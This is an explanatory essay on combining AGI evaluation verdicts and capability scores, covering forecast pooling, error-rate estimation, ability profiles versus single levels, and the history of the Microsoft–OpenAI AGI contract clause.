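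A 2026 essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the problem extends well beyond levels. Anyone who says that AI progress is speeding up, or that one model was a big leap, needs a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Test scores usually don't provide one. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but not "50% better".

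How large an AI advance appears can depend on the scale used to measure it. METR's 50% time horizon was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, it was a little more than one doubling. According to the essay, nobody yet knows which scale is right, or whether "AI capability" is definite enough to have one.

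Some averages are still useful. Survey researchers routinely average answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the essay accepts that with enough respondents these averages usually put opinions in the right order. But an AGI analyst has only a handful of schemes and often wants to know how close a system is to a threshold, which the order alone doesn't show.

### Pooling probabilities

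Probabilities share a scale if they refer to the same event. The forecaster calculates one probability for each scheme from its verdict and error rates, then pools them. Linear pooling averages the probabilities. Logarithmic pooling converts each one to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), averages those, and converts the result back. For probabilities of 50% and 99%, the linear pool is 74.5% and the logarithmic pool is about 91%.

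Logarithmic pooling gives near-certain forecasts a lot of influence, and a single forecast of 100% overrides all the others. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) notes that theorists have recommended the method for well-calibrated forecasters whose judgements are independent given the outcome. AGI schemes probably don't meet either condition yet.

Both kinds of pool give a result between the lowest and highest inputs, which can be too cautious. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, explain why with a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it land heads. Each gives a 2/3 probability that the coin is the two-headed one. The best combined forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. Their forecasts are identical in both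 cases, so no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right both times.

If two AGI schemes rely on the same benchmark results, a second yes adds little, just as a second forecaster adds little after seeing the same coin flip as the first. If the schemes use separate evidence and both give a yes, the combined forecast should be more extreme than the forecast from either scheme alone.

Forecasters often correct for this caution by extremising, which pushes the pooled probability away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the formula

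new probability = *p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

which multiplies the log-odds by *a*. With *a* = 2.5, a pool of 70% becomes 89%. One of their reasons is that errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. If the right forecast is 99%, nobody can be much too high but many people can be much too low, which drags down the average. The other is that forecasters who know they are missing information sensibly hold back. Averaging keeps that caution even though the group as a whole has more information than any of its members.

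In the coin example, *a* should be 1 for a shared flip and 2 for separate flips. For five schemes whose errors correlate at 0.7, a rough estimate of *a* based on the effective number is 1.3, if the forecaster began at 50%.

Extremising has a good record with human forecasters. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a one-parameter method on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and the method beat several widely used alternatives. But Baron and colleagues have found cases where the best *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports that a fixed *a* of √3 slightly increased the average squared error of language models' forecasts, from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

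Extremising can move an AGI forecast in the wrong direction because the formula treats 50% as neutral. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10%, and two schemes with separate evidence would each raise her to 30%. Together they justify about 62%, but extremising the 30% with *a* = 2 gives 16%. She should extremise away from her starting probability instead, which amounts to multiplying the likelihood ratios and then discounting for shared errors.

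Which simple average is used seems to matter much less. When *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question from a language-model system, the error was 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1142 with the mean after dropping the highest and lowest forecasts.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Pooling verdicts requires the judges' error rates, which AGI schemes don't have. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate judges' error rates without knowing any of the right answers. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes their original problem as inferring patients' true responses from the answers on record. The method takes a table of several judges' verdicts on the same cases and starts with a guess about each case, such as the share of judges who said yes. It uses those guesses to estimate how often each judge is right, uses the accuracies to improve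 the guesses, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The output is a probability for each case and an estimated accuracy for each judge.

Here is one round with three invented schemes and five invented systems, in a simplified version that gives each scheme a single accuracy.

| System | Scheme A | Scheme B | Scheme C | Starting guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
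| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 95% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | No | No | No | 0% | 4% |
| 4 | No | No | Yes | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | 33% | 23% |

Scheme A's accuracy is the average probability that its verdicts are right under the starting guesses. The probabilities for its five verdicts are 100%, 67%, 100%, 67% and 33%, which average 73%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 67% for C. The starting guesses also imply that 47% of the systems deserve a yes, which is odds of 0.875.

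A yes from a scheme then multiplies the odds by the ratio of its accuracy to its error rate, and a no divides them by that ratio, which is 2.75 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. For System 5, the odds are 0.875 × 2.75 / (4 × 2), or 0.30, which is a probability of 23%. Systems 4 and 5 started equal, with one yes each, but System 5 now has the higher probability because its yes came from A, which agrees with the others more often than C does. In the next round, B's accuracy would rise to 87% and C's would fall to 60%.

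The method rates schemes as more accurate when they agree with others, but agreement is a good guide to accuracy only if the schemes err independently. Suppose A and B rely on the same flawed benchmark, and C is right about all five systems. The verdicts are the same as before, so the calculation still rates C as the least accurate scheme, although C has made no mistakes and A has made three. The probability of a yes has risen from 67% to 83% for System 2, where the right answer is no, and fallen from 33% to 14% for System 4, where the right answer is yes, and more rounds would move both probabilities further in the wrong direction.

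*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies the method's key assumption as the independence of labels given the true answer. Kohli applied the method to the nine language models, whose errors were far from independent, and it got 70.7% of the sentence pairs right, compared with 72.0% for a plain majority vote. On another dataset, it did slightly better than the majority vote.

Checking verdicts against a few known answers can reveal a shared error. In the invented example, finding out what Systems 2 and 4 could do would show that A and B were wrong about both systems and C was right. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set for this purpose. They also found that the average correlation isn't enough to diagnose the problem. When a small group of judges has its own blind spot, the measured correlation can fall even as majority decisions become less reliable.

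Another difficulty is that the full model often overfits small datasets, as *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns. It estimates a separate rate for every kind of mistake, such as calling an Expert system Competent. Each judge therefore needs two error rates when there are two possible verdicts and 20 when there are five levels, but few AGI schemes have rated as many as 20 systems.

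The model also assumes that each case has one true answer. If four schemes measure economic usefulness and a fifth measures learning efficiency, the fifth scheme's verdicts will differ from the others' more often, and the model will give it a low accuracy estimate even if it measures learning perfectly.

### Placing systems and schemes on one scale

If a strict scheme gives a no where most schemes give a yes, the Dawid–Skene method counts many of its verdicts as mistakes, although the scheme may just have a higher threshold. Item-response models can allow for this by estimating how demanding each test is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose method underlies the Epoch index, assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

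To combine verdicts, an analyst could treat each scheme as a single test item:

P(yes) = σ(*a* × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve from the earlier item-response example, *a* is the scheme's slope, and the difficulty acts as its threshold. The input is again a table of verdicts, which may have gaps as long as enough systems have verdicts from more than one scheme. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the observed verdicts most probable. The result places the systems and the schemes' thresholds on one scale.

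If two schemes both have a slope of 1, a system with a capability of 1 has a 73% chance of a yes from a lenient scheme with a difficulty of 0 and a 12% chance from a strict one with a difficulty of 3. The most likely result is therefore a yes from the lenient scheme and a no from the strict one, which can happen without either scheme being wrong. A yes from the strict scheme alone would be surprising, and a good reason to check whether the two schemes measure the same thing.

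The method depends on that common construct, and Ho and colleagues concede that a single number for capability is an oversimplification. Shared errors would also distort the model's estimates, as they do with Dawid–Skene. The method needs plenty of data. The Epoch work used around 40 benchmarks and 200 models, and each result was a score rather than a yes-or-no verdict.

The model reports distances between systems, but this doesn't solve the problem of unequal levels. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the distances depend on the choice of curve. With the usual curve and a slope of 1, a model that scores 88% on a benchmark is 3 units above one that scores 27%. A different curve would give a different distance, and the data can rarely show which is right. In one comparison, the usual curve and one made of straight lines fitted benchmark results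 about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation.

Analysts can drop the assumption that every test follows the same curve, but the scale then shows only the order of the systems. The same is true if schemes never make a mistake. When every system above a scheme's threshold gets a yes and every system below it gets a no, the verdicts show which thresholds each system has passed but not the distances between them. The order may still be useful, because a forecaster can check whether a system is above the lenient threshold and below the strict one without knowing those distances.

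### What to report

A combined figure is useful only when reported with its spread and the names of any outlying schemes. Suppose five schemes that seem to measure the same construct put a system at 45, 60, 62, 65 and 68 on a common scale. The average is 60 and the standard deviation is 8.9, so the usual formula for independent estimates gives a standard error of 4 points.

Shared errors make the standard error calculated from the spread of the five scores far too small, because an error that moves all five together does not change the differences between them. If the errors correlate at 0.7, those differences reflect only 30% of the error variance. The full variance is then about 265 instead of 79, and the standard error of the average is about 14 points. With a correlation of 0.3, it would be about 7. Since nobody knows the correlation for AGI schemes, a careful report would give both figures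 and the assumption behind each.

The score of 45 also needs an explanation, which an average would hide. In *AIA Forecaster*, a "supervisor" agent that investigated disagreements between forecasts did substantially better than the simple average. An analyst can do the same by checking the harness, tasks and settings of the scheme that gave 45. If its run failed halfway through, someone should repeat it. If it is the only scheme that tests what a system remembers after several weeks, the report should give 45 separately for long-term memory, and the other four schemes' average of about 64 for what they all measure.

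## A single level compared with a full capability profile

Even a scheme used on its own can lose information about a system. To produce a headline level, it combines scores for separate abilities into one number, so readers can't see which abilities are weak. Converting that number to a level also hides how close the system is to the next one.

Suppose two hypothetical systems are each scored out of 100 on ten abilities. One scores 60 on everything. The other scores 90 on five abilities and 30 on the other five, so its average is also 60. If a job requires at least 50 in all ten abilities, only the even system can do it. If a job requires only the uneven system's five strong abilities, each at 80 or above, only the uneven system can do it. Someone who sees just the averages can't tell which system to use for either job.

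### How much a strength can offset a weakness

The ordinary average belongs to a family called power means. For *n* ability scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *p*, the power mean is

M(*p*) = ((*s*₁ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

An exponent *p* of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. The even system scores 60 under all of them, but the uneven system's score depends on *p*.

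| Average | Exponent | Uneven system's score | Points at 90 worth one point at 30, for small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 60 | 1 |
| Geometric | 0 | 52 | 3 |
| Harmonic | −1 | 45 | 9 |
| Minimum | Falls without limit | 30 | No number is enough |

The last column shows how much a gain in a strong ability offsets a loss in a weak one. Under the arithmetic mean, one point gained offsets one point lost. Under the harmonic mean, it takes nine points gained to offset one point lost, and under the minimum, no gain in the strong ability offsets the loss.

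How much a strength in one ability should offset a weakness in another depends on the work. A system that reasons poorly may still pass an exam because it knows so much, so some offsetting is realistic for exams. If a software project fails whenever the system forgets the customer's instructions, excellent coding can't make up for the forgetting, and the system's lowest score is a better guide.

Hendrycks and colleagues require all 100 points for AGI, so the choice of average can't change whether a system qualifies, but it can make a system that falls short look much closer to AGI or much further from it.

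### Why GPT-5 scores both 57% and 24%

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 10 out of 10 for both reading and writing and mathematics, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for on-the-spot reasoning and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 3 for speed and 0 for storing long-term memories. The total is 57%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* uses an earlier version of these scores, which added up to 58%, and gives GPT-5 an overall score of 24%.

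To get that figure, the paper calculates the power mean of the ability scores for exponents from −1 to 1, then averages the results by dividing the area under the curve by the width of the range, which is 2. GPT-5 scores 58% at an exponent of 1 (the arithmetic mean), 50% at 0.5, 16% at 0 and almost nothing at −0.5 or below. A system with equal scores for every ability would have a flat curve, so its final score would equal its arithmetic mean.

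GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, and a single zero reduces the geometric mean to zero and makes the harmonic mean's formula divide by zero. The paper therefore replaces zeros with 0.0001%. It describes this floor as too small to affect the ability scores, but the choice of floor has a large effect on the combined score. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would rise from 16% to 39% and its final score from 24% to about 36%. A memory test with 50 questions couldn't reliably distinguish a system at 0.0001% from one at 1%.

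Most of the gap between GPT-5's arithmetic mean of 58% and its 24% on the stricter measure comes from memory storage. The paper describes a hypothetical successor that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its arithmetic mean would be only 3 points higher, at 61%, but its score on the stricter measure would more than double, to about 55%. A system with no memory storage and perfect scores for the other nine abilities would get about 38% on the stricter measure. Ranking that system below the successor makes sense if almost everything a system does depends on storing memories, but much less sense if it can do most of its work within one session or keep good notes.

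The paper also argues that the stricter scores fit other evidence better. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier ARC Prize test, which is closer to the model's stricter score of 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4's stricter score of 7% is close to the 6% it scored on a set of hard reasoning tasks. This is weak support because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and an easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

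Even the ten ability scores are averages. GPT-5's 60% for hearing combines 100% for speech recognition and 67% for the quality of its voice with zeros for distinguishing speech sounds, keeping rhythm and judging music. The 60% would mislead both a user who wants transcripts and one who wants help with a song. More detailed scores would help them, but each additional score would need its own tests.

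### Unequal weights and repeated tests

Giving every ability the same weight is also a judgement about what matters. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, argues that zeros for speed and memory storage shouldn't each lower the score by 10 points, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds would weight each ability by how closely it is tied to the general factor in human test data and how much other abilities depend on it. In one example, reasoning gets 14%, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%.

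With those weights, GPT-5 would score about 64% instead of 57%, an odd result for a proposal motivated partly by the lack of memory. The example gives memory storage only 7%, less than its equal share of 10%, and favours several abilities in which GPT-5 is strong. A larger weight for memory would lower the score, but in any weighted sum, a zero on one ability lowers the total by no more than that ability's weight. Someone who thinks a system without memory can't be generally intelligent should change how the scores combine, for example by requiring a minimum for each ability.

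The human data may not suit AI models, because their abilities seem to divide differently from people's. Reynolds calls the weights illustrative and recommends reporting the equal-weight total beside a range of weighted totals. A difference of more than 10 points would mean that the weights matter for that system, and a difference of less than 5 would mean that they hardly matter. GPT-5's difference is 7 points, which falls between these thresholds.

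Reynolds also objects that a profile records performance at one moment. A model might score 70% on reasoning problems today and 30% on similar ones tomorrow, in a new session. To check for such changes, evaluators would repeat the tests after one day, three days and a week, without carrying over any context. They would also reword questions and remove tools. They would then calculate how well the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses persists, how much newly taught material it retains, and whether it corrects its mistakes over several attempts.

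The pattern of scores could persist while the system gets much worse. If every score halves, the new profile correlates perfectly with the old one, so Reynolds would also report the change in the average score.

These tests could also show how much a harness contributes to a score. In an invented example, two systems each score 80% at retrieving information with all their tools. Without the tools, one falls to 20% and the other to 65%. Reynolds would score systems with few or no tools, because a broken tool would leave the first system unable to retrieve most information. A customer whose tools rarely fail might prefer the score with tools.

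### Cutting a score into levels

Even if a scheme combines abilities sensibly and its total score predicts some outcome, such as the share of projects a system completes, replacing the score with a yes or no weakens the prediction. In *The Cost of Dichotomization*, Cohen (1983) calculated that splitting a normally distributed score at the mean into "high" and "low" multiplies its correlation with the outcome by 0.798. Under typical conditions, a study that splits scores this way loses as much statistical power as it would by discarding 38% of its cases.

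The loss grows as the cut moves away from the middle. *Artificial Dichotomization* gives the general formula for the multiplier:

multiplier = φ(*z*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

Here *q* is the share of systems above the cut, *z* is the cut's distance from the mean in standard deviations, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *z*.

| Share of systems that pass | Multiplier | A correlation of 0.6 becomes |
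|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.585 | 0.35 |
| 1% | 0.268 | 0.16 |

The shares refer to the AI systems in the comparison, so even a threshold at the 99th percentile of skilled adults has a multiplier of about 0.8 if half of the systems pass it. If none pass, the verdict is the same for every system and can't help predict which will do better.

A scale with several levels loses much less information than a single yes or no. If each of five levels contains a fifth of the systems, and the analyst represents each level by its average score, the multiplier is about 0.95. The levels in actual schemes may be much less balanced. If four-fifths of current systems are at one level, a forecaster learns little from hearing that a new system is at that level too.

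Converting scores into levels also exaggerates small differences near a threshold. If the threshold is 50 and a system's true score is 51, with a standard error of 4 points, the system would fail about 40% of repeated tests. Reporting "51, give or take 4" makes this uncertainty clear, while reporting only "Competent" puts the system in the same category as one that scores 89.

MacCallum concludes that in psychological research, it is generally more appropriate to keep full scores than to cut them into categories. Cutting can make effects look smaller, but Delaney and Maxwell show that it can sometimes inflate an apparent effect when researchers use two related predictors and cut only one. For example, a forecaster who has a yes-or-no verdict on learning and a full score for memory may attribute to memory some effects of differences in learning that the verdict hides, and so overestimate how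 much memory matters.

### DeepMind's profile and its human baselines

The Google DeepMind framework avoids merging different abilities into one score. Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation of outputs such as speech and actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. Metacognition includes a system's knowledge of its own thinking, such as how likely its answer is to be right. Two other faculties, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

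Burnell and colleagues propose evaluating a system in three stages. Evaluators first give the system many private tasks for each faculty, with independent checks on the tasks and the results. The tasks should vary in difficulty and format, so that a system doesn't get a low reasoning score just because it handles multiple choice badly. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators build a profile from the percentage of adults the system outperforms on each faculty.

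Each percentage should come with an estimate of its uncertainty. The tasks may be poor or too similar, the system may answer differently when it repeats them, or a test may measure the wrong faculty. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical facts, the result reflects its search ability as well as its memory.

Comparing a system with people makes each of its scores easier to understand, but the ten scores together can still mislead. Few people would beat the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and scores were normally distributed, one in eleven would. Requiring at least median performance on every faculty therefore sets a much higher bar than "as capable as the average adult" suggests.

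The paper's only profiles are three hypothetical examples, and Burnell and colleagues don't think existing benchmarks are good enough to produce a reliable profile of a real system. To fill the largest gaps, they announced a $200,000 competition in March 2026 for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Burnell and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well the faculties predict performance in real work. A system that plans badly should struggle with long projects, but researchers have not yet shown that it does. In the meantime, they say that anyone deploying a system must also test it on the actual work.

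### Predicting success from a task's demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) profiled real models and tested the resulting predictions in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), describes questions and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes a competent person. Each question gets a level on every scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more.

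GPT-4o assigned these levels to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using written descriptions and examples of each level. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success. To estimate this level, Zhou and colleagues group questions by their demand on that scale and leave out any that are more demanding on another scale. Otherwise, difficult mathematics might lower a model's score for scientific knowledge. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each level.

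For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this gives an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. The model answered 62% of the questions in that analysis correctly. Adding 500 copies of the hardest questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. The estimate also stays the same when researchers add other models to the study, whereas estimates on an item-response scale like Epoch's can change.

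The shared scales help explain failures that an average would hide. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it has only 2 on the second scale, where the task needs 4. Its average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is 1.25, so someone comparing averages would wrongly expect it to succeed easily.

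A single benchmark score may mix abilities in ways its designers didn't intend. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those their questions appear to measure. Nine of the benchmarks had no overlap, and the highest overlap was 40%. These figures depend on GPT-4o's ratings and on the team's standard for what counts as measuring an ability. Microsoft's *ADeLe* adds that one model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one, so a yes or no answer to whether a model can reason depends heavily on the test.

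Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each of 15 language models. Each predictor used a question's demands, and how hard the question was to guess, to estimate whether the model would answer correctly. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. They compared the predictors with two alternatives that use the question's text instead of its demands.

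| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |

On entirely unseen benchmarks, the demand-based predictors fell to 0.75, and the alternatives fell much further. On unseen tasks, the demand-based probabilities differed from actual success rates by about 2 percentage points on average, compared with 7.5 for the fine-tuned model.

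Microsoft's account puts accuracy on new tasks at about 88%, which doesn't match these results. In the 2025 preprint, 0.88 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, and an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of predictions are right.

The results show that knowing what a question demands helps predict whether a model will answer it correctly, but not that 18 ability scores predict better than one. Zhou and colleagues compare their predictors with average accuracy, which has an AUROC of 0.5 because it gives every question the same probability. A fairer baseline would combine one overall ability score with one difficulty rating for each question. Zhou and colleagues also report that six of the scales predict about as well as the full set.

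The predictors learn from each model's past results and don't use its 18 ability scores directly. Zhou and colleagues say that comparing the ability scores with a task's demands can also predict performance, but they consider the trained predictors better. The questions were all text, the most capable model tested was OpenAI's o1, and the estimates for understanding other minds used only about 300 questions. This success may not carry over to agents that work for weeks.

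### The case for one number

Separate ability scores are noisier than a total score because each rests on fewer questions. Suppose a grader can ask only 100 questions and a system answers about half of them correctly. The total has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the questions are divided equally among ten abilities, each ability score has a standard error of about 16 points.

Measurement noise can make a system that is equally strong in every area look uneven. If each of the ten tests has a 5% chance of falsely reporting a weakness, and the errors are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one does. A developer could then spend months trying to fix a memory problem the system doesn't have.

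Educational testers face the same problem when schools want separate scores for each topic in an exam. In 2008, the statistician Shelby Haberman proposed that a subscore is worth reporting only if it predicts the true subscore better than the total does. The true subscore is the average a person would get over endless equivalent tests. In terms of reliability, the criterion is

subscore reliability > *r*² × total reliability

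where *r* is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total.

Suppose a memory subscore has a reliability of 0.6 and the total has a reliability of 0.95. If true memory and the true total correlate at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.77. This exceeds 0.6, so the total predicts true memory better than the memory subscore does, and the subscore fails the criterion. If the correlation is 0.6, the right-hand side is only 0.34, so the subscore is worth reporting.

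Scores on AI benchmarks share a general factor, so many subscores would probably fail, especially when a study mixes old and new models. Some would pass with more testing. In the first example, making the memory test about 2.7 times as long would raise its reliability from 0.6 to 0.8, which is enough to pass. A suitably weighted combination of the subscore and the total can be more accurate than either alone.

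Haberman's criterion concerns differences between test-takers, so when applied to AGI it can exclude a weakness that all the models share. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for memory storage. If every model in a group truly lacks it, the subscore doesn't vary and can't meet the criterion, but the zero still matters a lot to someone planning a long project. The ADeLe Team makes a related point about factor analysis, which can't detect an ability that every model in a generation has or that every model lacks. A profile should therefore include a shared weakness if the tests establish it reliably, even when it doesn't help to rank the models.

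### When a level is enough

A single level is enough when the user's decision depends on the same combined score and threshold that define the level. For example, a forecaster whose question resolves when a system reaches Expert under a named scheme needs to predict that placement, regardless of what the level leaves out. A level is also enough to roughly compare models from different years, or to choose which of fifty models to test more closely. In those cases an error does little harm, and most abilities have probably improved together.

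A profile is needed when a weakness in one ability could make the system fail, or when users need different abilities. For month-long software projects, a forecaster should look at the system's planning and its memory between sessions before its total score. Someone who wants short documents translated can largely ignore both. Rules that apply to one dangerous capability also need a score for that capability, because a low average on other abilities doesn't make it safe.

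People need the total score and its margin of error whenever a system is close to a threshold. Those two figures may be enough if the only question is whether the system will cross that threshold. If people disagree about how to combine the scores into a total, they need the separate scores, because GPT-5's zero for memory can't be worked out from its total of 57%.

A scheme can publish its level with the total, the ability scores, their margins of error and the rule that combines them. If it can't include enough questions for ten reliable scores, it could group similar abilities and report three or four scores. It should still score separately any ability whose absence could stop the system from doing the work. For example, averaging GPT-5's 0% for memory storage with its 40% for memory retrieval would have given 20% and hidden that it couldn't store new memories at all.

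## What happens when a contract depends on one verdict

From 2019 until at least early 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The contract required a yes or no, with billions of dollars at stake, whereas a forecaster can respond to a doubtful yes by raising a probability a little. The companies changed the terms several times, and each version had a different rule for who decides whether AGI exists and by what measure.

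### A licence that stopped at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In the announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft would have no such rights to an AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one.

The announcement described an AGI as a system that could master more fields than any one person, each to the level of a world expert. The contract, which became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, used a different definition. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the 36-page agreement uses the wording of OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system with expert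 knowledge of forty sciences that needs a person to check every step might meet the announcement's definition, but it isn't autonomous enough to meet the contract's.

According to the company's website, quoted by VentureBeat in November 2023, the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board would determine when the company had "attained AGI". Three of the six, including Altman and Brockman, were OpenAI executives. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, called the arrangement unusual but saw no legal obstacle to it. He foresaw a possible "big dispute" because Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission. Outsiders could have confirmed that the board had voted but had no agreed test of whether its decision was right.

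The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019 because industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. If losing the technology would cost Microsoft a hypothetical $100 billion, the expected cost is $1 billion at a 1% chance of losing it and $20 billion at a 20% chance. The clause could therefore become far more expensive for Microsoft as that chance rises, even if its wording stays the same.

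### The reported $100 billion test

The next version is known only from the press. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Simon Willison (2026) quotes a summary of a December 2024 report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. According to documents OpenAI gave investors, that total was about $100 billion.

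The maximum existed because OpenAI had capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the first round. Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay those investors in full. That protected Microsoft from an early verdict, but it had little to do with intelligence. A modest chatbot could pass if it sold enough advertising, and a price war might keep a brilliant system from passing.

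The reported test is whether a system can generate $100 billion in profits, which requires a forecast. If a system had earned $5 billion, OpenAI could argue that the other $95 billion would follow, and Microsoft could reply that competitors would take it. Counting only past profits, which accountants can check, would have left less to argue about but delayed the trigger by years.

By 2025, negotiations between OpenAI and Microsoft had turned bitter, partly because the companies couldn't agree on what AGI meant, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Slashdot's *What is AGI?*. OpenAI executives reportedly believed they were close to declaring AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

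### The expert panel

In October 2025, the companies published new terms. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, as well as Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if that had not already ended in 2030. Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and to offering its models to developers through the Azure cloud service, would last only until AGI. But Microsoft would no longer lose access to the models and products themselves, because that licence now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI.

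OpenAI still gained from an early verdict that it had reached AGI. The revenue share was reportedly about 20%, so each year's delay in the verdict was worth roughly $2 billion to Microsoft for every $10 billion of OpenAI's revenue. Microsoft also owned about 27% of OpenAI, so its shares would gain about 27 cents in value, ignoring taxes, for each dollar OpenAI kept instead of paying to Microsoft. This reduced the conflict of interest, but most of it remained.

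The panel fixed the problem of letting the company that profits from a yes give the verdict, but it did not settle which definition of AGI to apply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* found it unclear how the panel would work or what definition it would use, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* noted that the companies had published neither criteria nor members. In February 2026, after OpenAI announced new investors, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Neither had been published in full, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly what the definition and process were.

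Even a panel told to apply the charter's wording would have had to interpret it. Suppose a system outperforms people in jobs that employ 40% of workers and pay 55% of all wages. An honest panel could conclude that the system does "most economically valuable work" if it counted wages, but reach the opposite verdict from the same evidence if it counted workers. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* also questioned whether anyone can measure such performance before a system is in real use, or when legal or ethical concerns slow its adoption.

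The published terms also don't cover what happens after a panel rejects a declaration. If a panel wrongly approves 10% of premature declarations and its errors are independent, a company that can make five premature declarations has a 41% chance of getting one approved. A contract can guard against this by requiring a long wait or new evidence before the next attempt.

### Payments that no longer depend on progress

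The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and that these payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud.

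The announcement never mentions AGI. Willison presents the end of the clause as his own reading of the announcement's phrase about technology progress. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports more firmly that the companies scrapped the clause, and quotes an unnamed person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

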